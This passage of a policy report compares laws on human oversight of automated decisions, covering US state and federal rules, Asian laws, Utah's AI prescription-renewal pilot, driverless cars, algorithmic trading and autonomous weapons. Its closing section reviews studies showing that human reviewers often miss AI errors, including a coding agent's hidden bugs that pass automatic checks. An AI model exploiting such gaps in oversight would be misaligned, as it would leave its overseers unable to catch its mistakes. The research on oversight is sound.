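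The attorney general's office has also said that it will focus on "egregious and intentional violations". In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objects on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that this statement doesn't bind future enforcement and gives firms nothing concrete to plan around. The Chamber asked for at least twelve months between publication of the final rules and the start of the duties, and complained that the state had published no estimate of compliance costs.

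xAI's lawsuit adds further doubt. The court's order arose from a challenge to the 2024 act, and KPA takes the view that the replacement removed the suit's immediate practical effect. But Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reported that enforcement was still suspended in October. According to Staney, the hold lasts until two weeks after the judge rules. The act could therefore take effect in January without anyone able to enforce it.

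Civil claims may give firms a stronger reason to keep careful reviewers. Under the act's accountability rules, using an automated system is no defence to a discrimination claim. The rules divide fault between the developer and the firm that used the system, and they void contracts in which either agrees to cover liability for the other's discrimination.

### California exempts systems with a real reviewer

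California's privacy agency finalised its rules on automated decisions in September 2025, and firms must comply from 1 January 2027, the day Colorado's act takes effect. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, compares the two. Colorado's act covers a system that helps a person decide, whereas California's rules cover only a system that replaces the person or substantially does so. The California rules don't apply if a human reviewer:

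- knows how to interpret and use the output
- analyses the output together with any other relevant information
- has the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis

An employer whose recruiters meet this test has no further duties under these rules. An employer whose software rejects applicants by itself must give them notice before using it and explain on request how it works. It must normally also choose between letting applicants opt out and have their case decided another way, and letting them appeal to a human who has authority to overturn the result. If it chooses the appeal, nobody has to look at an application before the software rejects it.

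The person who reviews an appeal needs similar skills, and must know how to interpret the output of the system that made the decision, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler (2025). Employers need not offer either option if they use a tool solely to assess whether someone can do the job, and the tool works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination. That exception could cover many hiring tests.

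California therefore rewards a human gate more than Colorado does, because a gate can exempt the whole system from the rules. This also recreates the incentive for firms to appoint nominal reviewers, which *Humanwashing* warned about. The three-part test is meant to prevent this, but it includes no presumption against the firm.

The two laws also cover different firms. California's rules apply only to businesses that have annual revenue of about $28 million or more, handle the personal data of at least 100,000 people or households, or earn most of their revenue from selling or sharing data. Colorado's law has no minimum size and includes non-profits. California also exempts personal data covered by federal financial privacy law, which excludes much bank lending from its rules.

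The agency narrowed its plans while drafting. National Law Review notes that the final text omits an early version's example of a spreadsheet analysis used to decide who gets promoted. Separate California employment rules, in force since 1 October 2025, are also accountability rules. Seyfarth explains that they confirm existing discrimination law applies to automated systems, including those that only help a person decide.

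Other states require less. Mills reports that Connecticut's new act, which began to apply on 1 October 2026, requires employers to state in mass layoff notices whether the layoffs involved AI. Employers can comply with this disclosure rule without giving anyone a review.

### Health insurers and therapists need a clinician

American law comes closest to the forecast in health care, where several states require a human decision before care can be denied. California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, allows only a licensed physician or another competent health professional to deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity, though insurers may use AI to prepare the case. Maryland has barred AI tools from denying, delaying or changing care since October 2025. Texas went further in September 2025 by forbidding insurers' reviewers to let an automated system make any part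 of an adverse decision. Arizona has required a medical director to review each such denial individually since July 2026.

These laws require an insurer to involve a clinician only when it wants to refuse treatment. Its software may approve a scan in seconds without one. The insurer keeps much of the saving because routine approvals can stay automatic, and a clinician is involved in the decisions where a mistake could leave a patient without treatment.

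These state insurance rules do not apply to most Americans with health cover through work, because their employers pay the medical bills themselves and federal law prevents states from applying insurance rules to such employers. A separate federal rule covers Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of the public scheme for older people. It requires a physician or other appropriate professional to review a proposed denial on grounds of medical necessity before the plan issues it.

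States have also restricted AI therapy. Since August 2025, Illinois has prohibited anyone from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it. Therapists may use AI for notes and scheduling, but they must review and approve any treatment plan it drafts, and AI may not hold therapeutic conversations with clients. The maximum fine is $10,000 per violation. A month earlier, Nevada banned AI systems from providing mental health care. The forecast has therefore already come true in both states for products sold as therapists. These laws are harder to apply to a general chatbot that someone uses for comfort.

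Colorado has joined both trends. National Law Review lists a law restricting AI in psychotherapy, in force since 12 August 2026, and another on AI in health insurance coverage decisions, which takes effect on 1 January 2027.

### Federal policy

President Trump's Executive Order 14365, signed in December 2025, tries to stop states from regulating AI in ways his administration considers burdensome. It singled out Colorado's 2024 act. The order directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify state laws that conflict with federal policy. States with such laws could lose some federal broadband money. The order also called for proposing a national law to Congress that would override conflicting state rules, except in some areas such as child safety.

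An executive order can't repeal a state law. Only Congress or a court can displace one, and in July 2025 the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI rules from a budget bill. The order may still have had an effect in Colorado, where the Justice Department supported xAI's challenge and legislators introduced the weaker act within days of the court's ruling. But local businesses had pressed for changes since 2024, and the legislature had already postponed the old act once, so the order was probably one cause among several.

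The same administration requires human oversight of the government's own AI. A White House budget office memorandum of April 2025, M-25-21, binds federal agencies but not private firms. It covers "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people. Agencies had until April 2026 to provide suitable human oversight, train the staff who operate these systems and offer people a way to appeal. Where practicable, a system must also have a fail-safe. Each agency decides whether a person approves decisions or monitors them, and its chief AI officer can waive the requirements. The memorandum drops a duty in the Biden administration's 2024 version to let people opt out of AI decisions where practicable.

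Banking supervisors' 2026 guidance on model risk, the danger that a bank relies on a faulty model, reportedly leaves out generative and agentic AI. A bank that lets an agent handle customer disputes must still operate safely and obey consumer law, but it can't use this guidance to determine whether an employee must approve the agent's actions.

Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027. They are more likely than their predecessors to consider national duties for AI firms, but President Trump could veto any bill, and overriding him would take two-thirds of each house. The most plausible compromise would trade some national requirements for limits on state law. If those requirements covered dangerous capabilities or child safety but not ordinary decisions, the country's first major AI statute could take away Coloradans' right to review without replacing it.

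### What binds firms in South Korea, China, Japan and Singapore

Of the Asian laws covered here, South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, is the closest to the EU AI Act. It sets duties for "high-impact" AI, which includes systems for hiring, loan assessment, medical devices and energy supply. A firm that offers such a system must provide for human management and supervision, plan for its risks, protect users and keep records. The act doesn't require a person to approve each result.

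Its sanctions are light, with a maximum administrative fine of 30 million won (roughly $20,000). A firm that fails to supervise its system would normally receive a corrective order first and be fined only if it ignored the order. The government also promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

Since March 2024, Korean privacy law has also given people the right to refuse a fully automated decision that significantly affects their rights or duties. The firm must then stop applying the decision or make it again with a person involved. If the firm relied on consent, a contract or a specific law, people cannot refuse and can only ask for an explanation or a review. These exceptions closely resemble the ones in Europe's Article 22 and will often cover online lenders.

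China's Personal Information Protection Law has given people a comparable right since November 2021. If an automated decision has a major effect on someone's interests, that person can demand an explanation and reject a decision made solely by automated means. The person has to object, so the general rule doesn't stop a firm from automating the decision at the outset.

China is stricter about particular uses. Its 2022 rules on online medical care forbid AI from generating prescriptions automatically and require a doctor to issue them. The same year, China's highest court told judges that AI may assist them but may not decide cases for them. Since December 2023, developers of highly autonomous decision systems that could endanger health or safety have needed an extra expert ethics review. The review takes place during research and development, so it checks the project, not each decision the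 system makes.

Japan relies mainly on cooperation. Its AI promotion act, which took full effect in September 2025, contains no fines and no general duty of human oversight. The government can investigate harmful uses and advise the firms responsible. Its guidelines for business recommend human judgment where appropriate, but a firm that ignores them breaks no law unless its system violates an existing rule, such as one on product safety or discrimination.

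Singapore published a governance framework for AI agents in January 2026. It advises firms to limit an agent's tools and access before deployment, then decide which actions a person must approve, such as payments and deleting data, where a mistake could be costly or irreversible. It also warns that approvers may grow careless and recommends checking whether their oversight still works. The framework offers more practical advice on human approval than any of the binding laws, but it is voluntary.

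### Do the rules agree?

The table includes the EU and Britain for comparison. "Before" means that a person must take part before the decision takes effect.

| Jurisdiction | Kind of rule | When a person must act | In force | Change since 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Ban on solely automated decisions; duty to design for oversight | Before, with exceptions; while the system runs | May 2018; December 2027 | Design duty delayed; looser ban proposed |
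| Britain | Right to review | After, on request | February 2026 | Loosened from a ban |
| Colorado | Right to review | After, if commercially reasonable | January 2027 | Replaced a broader act that never took effect |
| California | Opt-out or right to appeal | After, if the firm chooses appeals | January 2027 | New |
| Health insurance laws in several US states | Ban on automated denials | Before a denial | From 2025 | New and spreading |
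| Illinois and Nevada, therapy | Ban on AI acting as therapist | Before and during treatment | 2025 | New |
| US federal agencies | Duty to oversee high-impact AI | Agency decides | April 2026 | Opt-out dropped |
| South Korea | Duty to supervise; right to refuse | While the system runs; after, on request | January 2026; March 2024 | Tightened |
| China | Right to refuse; ban on automatic prescriptions | After, on request; before a prescription | November 2021; 2022 | General right unchanged |
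| Japan | Voluntary guidance | No general duty | Act in force September 2025 | New act without penalties |
| Singapore | Voluntary guidance for agents | Before risky actions, as advice | Published January 2026 | New |

The rules on gates differ. Only the EU bans significant decisions made without a person by default, and its exceptions are wide. Britain has dropped the same ban for most data. Elsewhere, the binding gates cover specific acts, such as denying treatment or writing a prescription. They are becoming more common in American health care, but the table shows no similar trend in any other field.

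There is also little agreement on whether developers must build in oversight. South Korea has adopted such a duty, the EU has postponed its own, and the American federal rule applies only to the government. A developer could therefore sell a hiring system with no override in Colorado, California, Britain or Japan without breaking any of the rules in the table, although its customers might need staff to review complaints.

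The most common binding requirement is a review after the decision. Britain, Colorado, South Korea and China all give people some way to challenge an automated decision, and the EU does so for exceptions to its ban. California lets firms offer appeals instead of opt-outs. The details vary. For example, a rejected job applicant in Colorado can ask for a review even if a recruiter made the decision with the help of an automated score, but one in Britain can't if the recruiter was meaningfully involved.

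The rules converge most clearly on who counts as a reviewer. British guidance, the Colorado act and the California rules all require someone who understands the output, considers other relevant information and has the authority to change the result. Drafters in all three places evidently wanted to rule out employees who approve whatever the screen shows. Firms can therefore train one group of reviewers for several markets, even though the law in each market requires their review at a different time.

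Accountability is broader still, because ordinary laws on discrimination, negligence and consumer protection apply to a firm whether it uses software or staff. But these laws don't count as convergence on human control.

The rules are therefore mostly converging on human review on request, but not on human approval in advance, and it is doubtful that they are converging on built-in oversight. A company selling one lending or hiring system in all these places would need a way to handle objections almost everywhere, and live supervision in South Korea and soon the EU. It would need a person to approve decisions in advance mainly in the EU, and there only where no exception applied. An agent that orders stock or writes code would usually need none of these.

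## Where the law lets a system act without a human

American law requires a human decision at more points in health care than in any other field, but Utah has begun to remove one of these requirements by letting software renew prescriptions. At first a doctor must approve each renewal, and later the software can renew without that approval. Regulators have gone further with driverless cars and automated share trading, and armies already own weapons that can fire without an operator choosing the target.

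### How Utah's prescription system works

State and federal laws let only licensed medical professionals prescribe (ABC News, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, 2026). In 2024 Utah's legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can agree to set aside a state rule for one company for up to 12 months if the agency that regulates the profession also signs the agreement. The office signed one with Doctronic, a health technology company, in October 2025, and Doctronic's service opened in January 2026.

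The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) describes a renewal in these steps:

1. The patient proves their identity online and uploads a photo of the pill bottle or its label.
2. The software looks for a more recent prescription in Surescripts, a national network of pharmacy records. If the dose or schedule has changed, a doctor takes over.
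3. The patient answers questions about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and whether the drug is working.
4. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, the software approves a supply of 30, 60 or 90 days. If they don't, a doctor takes over.
5. The pharmacist, who can see that the order came from an AI system, fills it or refers it to a Doctronic doctor.

The software can't start a treatment or change a dose, and patients must see a clinician after a limited number of renewals. The agreement listed 192 drugs, including blood pressure pills, antidepressants and contraceptives. The state has since removed flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, and butalbital, a barbiturate found in headache pills. Controlled substances and injections were never on the list. Each renewal reportedly costs $4, but this report's only source for that is an article on an anonymous website,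 Techdatorom's *Utah becomes first state to pilot AI for prescription renewals*.

### From approving every renewal to checking a sample

The agreement reduces doctors' review in three phases. For the first 250 patients, a doctor had to approve each renewal before it reached the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, a doctor would review each renewal afterwards. After that, doctors would review 5–10% of renewals each month.

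The state later tightened the first phase. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, before a group of medicines can leave that phase, doctors must now approve 250 prescriptions within the group and the office must agree. Under the original terms, 250 patients on blood pressure pills could have ended advance review for antidepressants too.

Accounts of the later phases differ. In *As Utah gives AI the power to prescribe some drugs, physicians warn*, Nolan (2026) reports that Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz described human review of a random 10% sample straight after the first 250 renewals in a category. The state told its medical board in April that a clinician would still review prescriptions soon after issue in the second phase, and that sampling would start only in the third. In either version, human approval before a prescription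 is issued ends after the first phase. A patient may then take the pills for days before a doctor reviews the case, and a doctor may never review it. The consumer group Public Citizen (2026) objects that human review becomes "episodic rather than continuous".

### The first five months

In May 2026 Utah published results from the first five months of its pilot, all from the phase in which doctors approve every renewal. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the others to a doctor. Doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, before approving the rest.

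A figure of 97% also appears in the results. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* explains that a second doctor looked at the cases in which the first wanted more information, and that in 97% of recommended renewals at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate. The percentages work out as follows for every 1,000 requests:

| What the software did | What the doctors thought | Requests |
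|---|---|---|
| Recommended renewal | First doctor agreed | 655 |
| Recommended renewal | First doctor wanted more information; second found renewal appropriate | 43 |
| Recommended renewal | Neither found renewal appropriate on the information gathered | 22 |
| Passed the case to a doctor | Doctor agreed that this was right | 193 |
| Passed the case to a doctor | Doctor thought it overcautious | 87 |

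The 91% figure is the better measure of agreement. Only cases where the first doctor disagreed with the software got a second review, so that review could only raise the score. The reviewers also worked for Doctronic, and the sample was small. But perfect agreement isn't a realistic target, because doctors disagree among themselves. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides the office prepared for the medical board, reports that the reviewers agreed with the software as often as they agreed with each other. It also reports that an outside evaluation has begun.

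Doctronic has cited a much higher figure, a 99.2% match with human clinicians. That figure comes from the company's own study of 500 urgent-care consultations and measures agreement on treatment plans, not renewals. In the same study, the software's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in only 81% of cases.

There is little evidence yet about how patients fare, which the system's agreement with doctors doesn't measure. About three months after launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents, and the company rated the system's disagreements with doctors as minor-to-moderate risk at worst. Outside testers who tried to mislead the system found weaknesses. The office had no robust evidence of benefits because it planned to measure most of them in later phases.

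### The medical board's objection

On 20 April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the programme immediately. Its members complained that they had learned of the agreement only after the service was live. They argued that a refill is a clinical decision, because the doctor may need to adjust the dose or notice a side effect. They also argued that patients who renew without this check can stay on outdated treatment for years. Mello (2026) adds in *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* that doctors use expiring prescriptions to bring patients in for preventive care.

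The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce argued in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) that the programme already met the standard of care because a doctor reviewed every decision. That is a good reason not to suspend the first phase, but it does not answer objections to the later ones, such as the concern of the American College of Physicians (ACP) about approving renewals without a doctor's review at the time.

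The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy gave a stronger answer in its May *Policy Memorandum* (2026). Doctors covering for colleagues often work through a queue of refill requests with little individual review, and Utah pharmacists are already allowed to dispense an emergency refill without asking the prescriber. Software that asks every patient about side effects may be an improvement on these practices.

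But the memorandum also concedes that pharmacists and emergency doctors deal with the patient in person, and that missing medical records matter most in long-term illness, which Doctronic's patients have. It nevertheless recommends that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records but not require it, because a strict requirement would shut out the about 22% of Utah adults who have no regular doctor. The memorandum also says the drug list excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, yet it proposes laboratory tests as a condition for renewing several blood thinners and a diuretic.

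### Who answers for a bad renewal

Every renewal carries the name of a licensed doctor. The state presents this as a safeguard and says in its published answers that licensing standards for these doctors are "untouched". But under the agreement, the licensing agency won't discipline a doctor merely for being the named prescriber on a renewal that the software handled, if the doctor had no direct contact with the patient. A patient can therefore sue the named doctor, but the doctor's licence is not necessarily at risk.

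Patients keep their ordinary right to sue Doctronic, although the company originally tried to limit it in its terms of service. The terms denied liability for malpractice and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The May memorandum proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals. The state now bars companies in the programme from broadly disclaiming liability, and requires them to self-insure or carry malpractice insurance that covers the AI. Doctronic has such a policy.

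### The autumn expansion

Doctors were still reviewing every order from Utah's prescribing system in July, ABC News reported. Early coverage had overstated how far the state had gone, including Nolan's claim in January that the system was prescribing with "no doctor required". The company expected to automate the process fully soon. The federal Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees software that makes medical decisions and could still object, but Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the agency has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene.

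Utah admitted other companies before Doctronic had finished the first phase. Legion Health already had an agreement to renew psychiatric prescriptions. In October 2026 the state added three pilots that could ultimately run without human review (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*). They cover prescription renewals, acne and physical therapy after childbirth (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*). Two large hospital systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have signed on to the state's experiment (Bruce, 2026, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*). The office's slides mention about 40 more proposals.

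Nolla Health's acne pilot goes beyond what Doctronic is allowed to do, because the software diagnoses a condition and starts a treatment, so its safeguards are tighter. The software may prescribe only low-risk creams and gels for adults, and in the first stage two doctors must independently approve each prescription. Nolla can leave that stage only if the software reaches at least 95% agreement with doctors and misses no mandatory stops. A severe injury would put doctors back in charge of every case.

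The state has also become more exact about the performance it requires. Doctronic's agreement uses how often its system agrees with doctors as a benchmark but sets no figure. Legion must exceed 98% over its first 250 requests and 99% over the next 1,000, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. Neither Doctronic's 91% nor its more generous 97% would meet Legion's thresholds.

### Driverless cars and the Cruise suspension

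California, which has the most developed permit system in the United States, also lets companies remove the human driver in stages. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and public deployment. Companies also need permission from the state's Public Utilities Commission to carry paying passengers. To test without a driver, a company must specify the roads and conditions its cars can handle, keep a communication link to remote staff, give the police a plan for dealing with the cars, and show that it can pay at least $5 million in damages. The DMV largely relies on the company's own testing, and no federal agency approves the driving software in advance.

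The suspension of Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), shows how quickly the state can withdraw permission. On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car struck her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, as it was programmed to do after a collision, and dragged her about 20 feet.

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, mainly on the grounds that the cars were unsafe for the public and that the company had misrepresented information about their safety. Officials said Cruise hadn't initially shown them the part of the video in which the car dragged the woman. Cruise could still test with a safety driver, so the state in effect required a human in the car again.

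Cruise then stopped its driverless cars nationwide. In 2024 it admitted to filing a false report with federal investigators and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. That December, after spending more than $10 billion on the robotaxi business, GM stopped funding it, citing the cost of expansion and growing competition. The regulator didn't close Cruise, but the company lost a year to the suspension while its main rival grew.

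That rival, Waymo, belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet. In February 2026 Waymo reported more than 400,000 paid rides a week in six American metropolitan areas. By then it had published results for 127 million driverless miles, with about 90% fewer serious-injury crashes than it would expect from human drivers in the same places. In an earlier paper in *Traffic Injury Prevention* (2025), the company's researchers found an 85% reduction over 56.7 million miles.

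These are Waymo's own analyses, but they rest on crash reports it must file under federal rules, and the difference is too large for the choice of benchmark alone to explain. They can't yet show whether Waymo prevents deaths, because American drivers cause only a little more than one death per 100 million miles, and chance could explain almost any result over 127 million miles. Averages also hide particular faults. In December 2025 Waymo recalled the software in more than 3,000 cars after some of them drove past stopped school buses in Austin and Atlanta.

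### What remote staff do

Waymo's remote staff advise its cars but don't drive them. When a car meets something confusing, such as a blocked lane, it can send them a question. They suggest an answer, and the software decides whether to follow it. Waymo told a US senator in February 2026 that it had about 70 of these workers on duty at any time for about 3,000 cars. With about one worker for every 43 cars, the staff couldn't watch every journey, let alone brake for a child who runs into the road.

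Remote staff still matter when many cars need help at once. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco put traffic lights out across much of the city. Waymo's software could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but it sometimes sent remote staff a request to confirm this first. That check was close to a decision gate, and so many requests arrived together that it left cars waiting in junctions. Waymo paused its service.

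Germany gives the remote human a firmer legal role than California does. Its 2021 law on autonomous driving requires a technical supervisor, a qualified person who can deactivate the vehicle and approve manoeuvres it proposes when it can't continue by itself. One supervisor may be responsible for several vehicles. California requires a communication link and leaves more of the arrangement to the company.

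California police also had nobody to ticket when a driverless car made an illegal turn. Since July 2026 they have been able to send the manufacturer a notice of noncompliance. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 deals with the same problem more fully by making an authorised company responsible for how the car drives. Neither rule would have covered the crash behind the Florida jury's 2025 verdict against Tesla, because that car had a driver who was supposed to pay attention.

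### Knight Capital and the market-access rule

Share trading shows what happens when people can intervene but can't do it fast enough. In late July 2012 Knight Capital, one of the largest share traders in the United States, began installing new software in stages on its eight order-routing servers, but a technician missed one. When the market opened on 1 August, incoming orders activated code on that server that Knight hadn't used since 2003. The code kept sending orders to the exchanges because it no longer registered that they had been filled.

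While handling 212 customer orders, Knight's system made 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes, almost 1,500 a second, and the company lost more than $460 million. The system had human oversight throughout. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails mentioning an error, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. Trying to fix the fault, engineers removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, and the old code then ran on all eight.

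In 2010, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had already adopted a rule to prevent this kind of accident. The market-access rule requires brokers to run automatic checks before an order reaches an exchange. The checks must block orders that would take a customer or the broker past a preset credit or capital limit, and orders whose price or size looks like a mistake. The broker must control the checks itself, and its chief executive must certify them every year. The rule doesn't require a person to approve orders, which move too fast for anyone to do so.

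Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but it hadn't connected the limit to any automatic control that could stop trading. In 2013 the SEC fined the company $12 million, in its first case under the rule. The trading loss was 38 times as large as the fine. Knight survived only because investors put in $400 million within days of the loss, and it merged with a competitor the following year.

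A later mistake at Citigroup supports the SEC's preference for automatic limits. In May 2022 a London trader who meant to sell $58 million of shares entered an order for $444 billion. The trader clicked past a long list of on-screen warnings. Automatic limits blocked $255 billion of the order. The rest went to a trading algorithm, which sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled. British regulators fined the bank £61.6 million, partly because its system let the trader dismiss the warnings without reading them all.

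European rules combine automatic limits with human monitoring. Trading firms must have a "kill" function that can cancel all their outstanding orders at once, and staff must monitor trading in real time, with alerts that reach them within five seconds. At Knight's rate, a system could make about 7,000 trades in those five seconds. Staff can help end a malfunction, but how much the firm loses before then depends on the preset limits.

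### Weapons that choose their own targets

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, revised in January 2023. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. It doesn't ban such weapons or require a person to approve each shot. Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which an officer can do by deciding where, when and against what to activate the weapon.

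Most controls on autonomous weapons apply before use. Senior officials must approve a weapon before development and again before the military fields it. Developers must test it under realistic conditions, including against an enemy who tries to interfere with it. The weapon must complete its attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask for instructions. Operators need clear procedures for switching it on and off.

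Some weapons are exempt from the senior review. The main exemption covers systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle, as long as an operator supervises them and they target objects such as missiles. The Phalanx gun on American warships, in service since 1980, can detect an incoming missile and fire at it automatically. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review, which is the directive's most important safeguard, in cases of urgent military need.

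No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. After 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed on 21 November 2026 to start drafting international rules. *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (The Science Diplomat, 2026) reports that experts have two years to draw up a text, and that governments left open whether it will be binding.

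The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) have led the campaign for binding law on autonomous weapons. The ICRC wants to ban autonomous weapons that are designed to attack human beings or whose effects people can't adequately predict, and to strictly limit the rest. Supporters argue that a machine can't weigh whether an attack is proportionate, and that nobody may be clearly responsible if it kills the wrong people. Most countries agree that new rules are needed. In November 2025 a committee of the UN General Assembly voted 156 to 5 to move towards negotiations.

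The United States and Russia were among the five. The United States argues that the laws of war already cover these weapons and that better targeting could spare civilians. In Geneva it proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia also resisted binding rules, according to The Science Diplomat. The Geneva conference works by consensus, so either of them could block a treaty there alone. A treaty would also be difficult to verify, because a drone that needs a person's approval to fire may look identical to one that doesn't, and a software update could turn one into the other.

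### What replaced the human

| Field | Limit on the task | Evidence required | Who answers for harm | How it stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prescriptions in Utah | Renewals of listed drugs; low-risk acne and physical therapy | Agreement with doctors, in stages | Company, its insurer and a named doctor | Referral to a doctor; state can cancel at any time |
| Driverless cars in California | Approved roads and conditions | Company's tests, then crash reports | Company, with at least $5 million available | Car stops itself; state can suspend permits |
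| Share trading in the US | Preset credit, price and size limits | Yearly review of the controls | Broker | Automatic block on orders |
| US autonomous weapons | Time, area and type of target | Military's own tests | Commanders and the state, under the laws of war | Operator switches it off; weapon ends its attack |

In all four fields, permission covers a narrow task and the system has some way to stop. The evidence behind that permission varies more. Utah and California measure how well a system performs and can keep or bring back the human if the results are bad. The SEC's rule covers only whether a trading program's mistakes stay within limits, not whether the program is any good. With weapons, the organisation that wants to use the system also judges the tests.

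Responsibility is also weakest for weapons. An injured pedestrian can sue a robotaxi company and a patient can sue Doctronic, but civilians harmed by an army's attack can rarely sue that army. The pattern therefore fits civilian licensing quite well but military practice only in part.

Authorities had different reasons for letting systems act without human approval. In high-speed trading and missile defence, requiring a person to approve each action would make the system useless, so rule-makers focused on limits set in advance. Doctors and drivers can already do the work of prescribing and driving taxis, so the case for removing them rests on cost and access, and regulators have asked for evidence before allowing it.

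People still oversee all of these systems by setting limits, reviewing samples, answering the cars' questions or keeping the power to switch them off. The forecast that law will insist on human control has therefore been right about requiring some oversight, but wrong about requiring a person to approve each decision, at least where a regulator can define the task narrowly enough to test. A general-purpose agent that might both book travel and negotiate contracts would be much harder to license this way, because there is no single task to test it on.

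A stop control also needs testing, like any other part of the system. The Cruise car stopped after hitting the pedestrian, then dragged her while carrying out a manoeuvre meant to make the scene safe.

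## Does human review catch the errors?

Laws that require human review rely on reviewers to notice and correct a system's mistakes. In most experiments, people miss many of these mistakes and sometimes overturn correct decisions. Legislators could respond by dropping the requirement, which would help systems that run without people. They could also demand proof that the review works, which would make the requirement harder to meet.

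### Risk scores and knee scans

In 2019 the computer scientists Ben Green and Yiling Chen asked several hundred online workers to predict whether criminal defendants, if released before trial, would miss court or be arrested again. Workers who saw an algorithm's risk score predicted better than those who didn't, but worse than the algorithm alone. They couldn't judge the algorithm's accuracy or their own. Seeing the scores also led them to predict higher risk for Black defendants and lower risk for white defendants, so people who are supposed to correct an algorithm's bias may add to it. The workers weren't judges, though, and they saw only a short profile of each defendant.

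Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 106 experiments in a 2024 meta-analysis. On average, people and AI working together did worse than the better of the two working alone. The losses came mainly in decision-making tasks, while tasks that involved creating something showed gains. When the people were better than the AI, combining them helped, but when the AI was better, adding people made the results worse. *Humanwashing* concludes that better models may lead to poorer outcomes from human-AI teams.

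In the same meta-analysis, people with AI did better on average than people without it. But a firm that is thinking of removing its reviewers needs to compare the team with the AI alone, and in that comparison the reviewers often did not help.

In a 2023 study by Wang and colleagues, 40 clinicians looked for a torn knee ligament in 200 MRI cases, with and without AI help. Their accuracy rose from 87.2% to 96.4% with the AI, but the researchers attributed 45.5% of the remaining errors to automation bias, meaning that clinicians trusted the AI when it was wrong. Over 8,000 diagnoses, that is about 1,020 errors without AI and 290 with it, including roughly 130 from automation bias. Experienced clinicians made such errors too.

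Reviewers can catch more errors when they have information the system lacks. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied staff in an American county who decide which reports of child neglect to investigate. A technical fault had made the county's software display some wrong risk scores. The staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. They had other information about the family, which gave them reason to doubt the score.

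### Checking an agent's work

Reviewing an AI agent's work means checking more than a single score. The agent may take dozens of steps to produce a result, which may look finished even if one step went wrong.

In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 programmers completed six short tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it contained an error that made an automatic check fail, and a comment explained what was wrong. In the remaining two, it contained an error that the check didn't detect. The researchers had warned participants that code could pass the check without meeting every requirement.

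The programmers fixed only 28 (39%) of the 71 hidden errors for which the researchers had results. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed the error, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. A manager would therefore learn very little by asking reviewers whether they are sure.

Programming skill and time spent mattered more. Beginners fixed 17% of the hidden errors and advanced programmers fixed 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the hidden error and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't, though they presumably spent some of the extra time making the repair.

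A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but not for long. Participants fixed a hidden error in 12 of 24 cases when the task came straight after one with a failed check, but in only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Those 11 cases came from six people, so the size of the drop is uncertain. The agent's code was faulty in two-thirds of the tasks. People who use a more reliable agent every day have less reason to be suspicious, so they may catch an even smaller share of errors.

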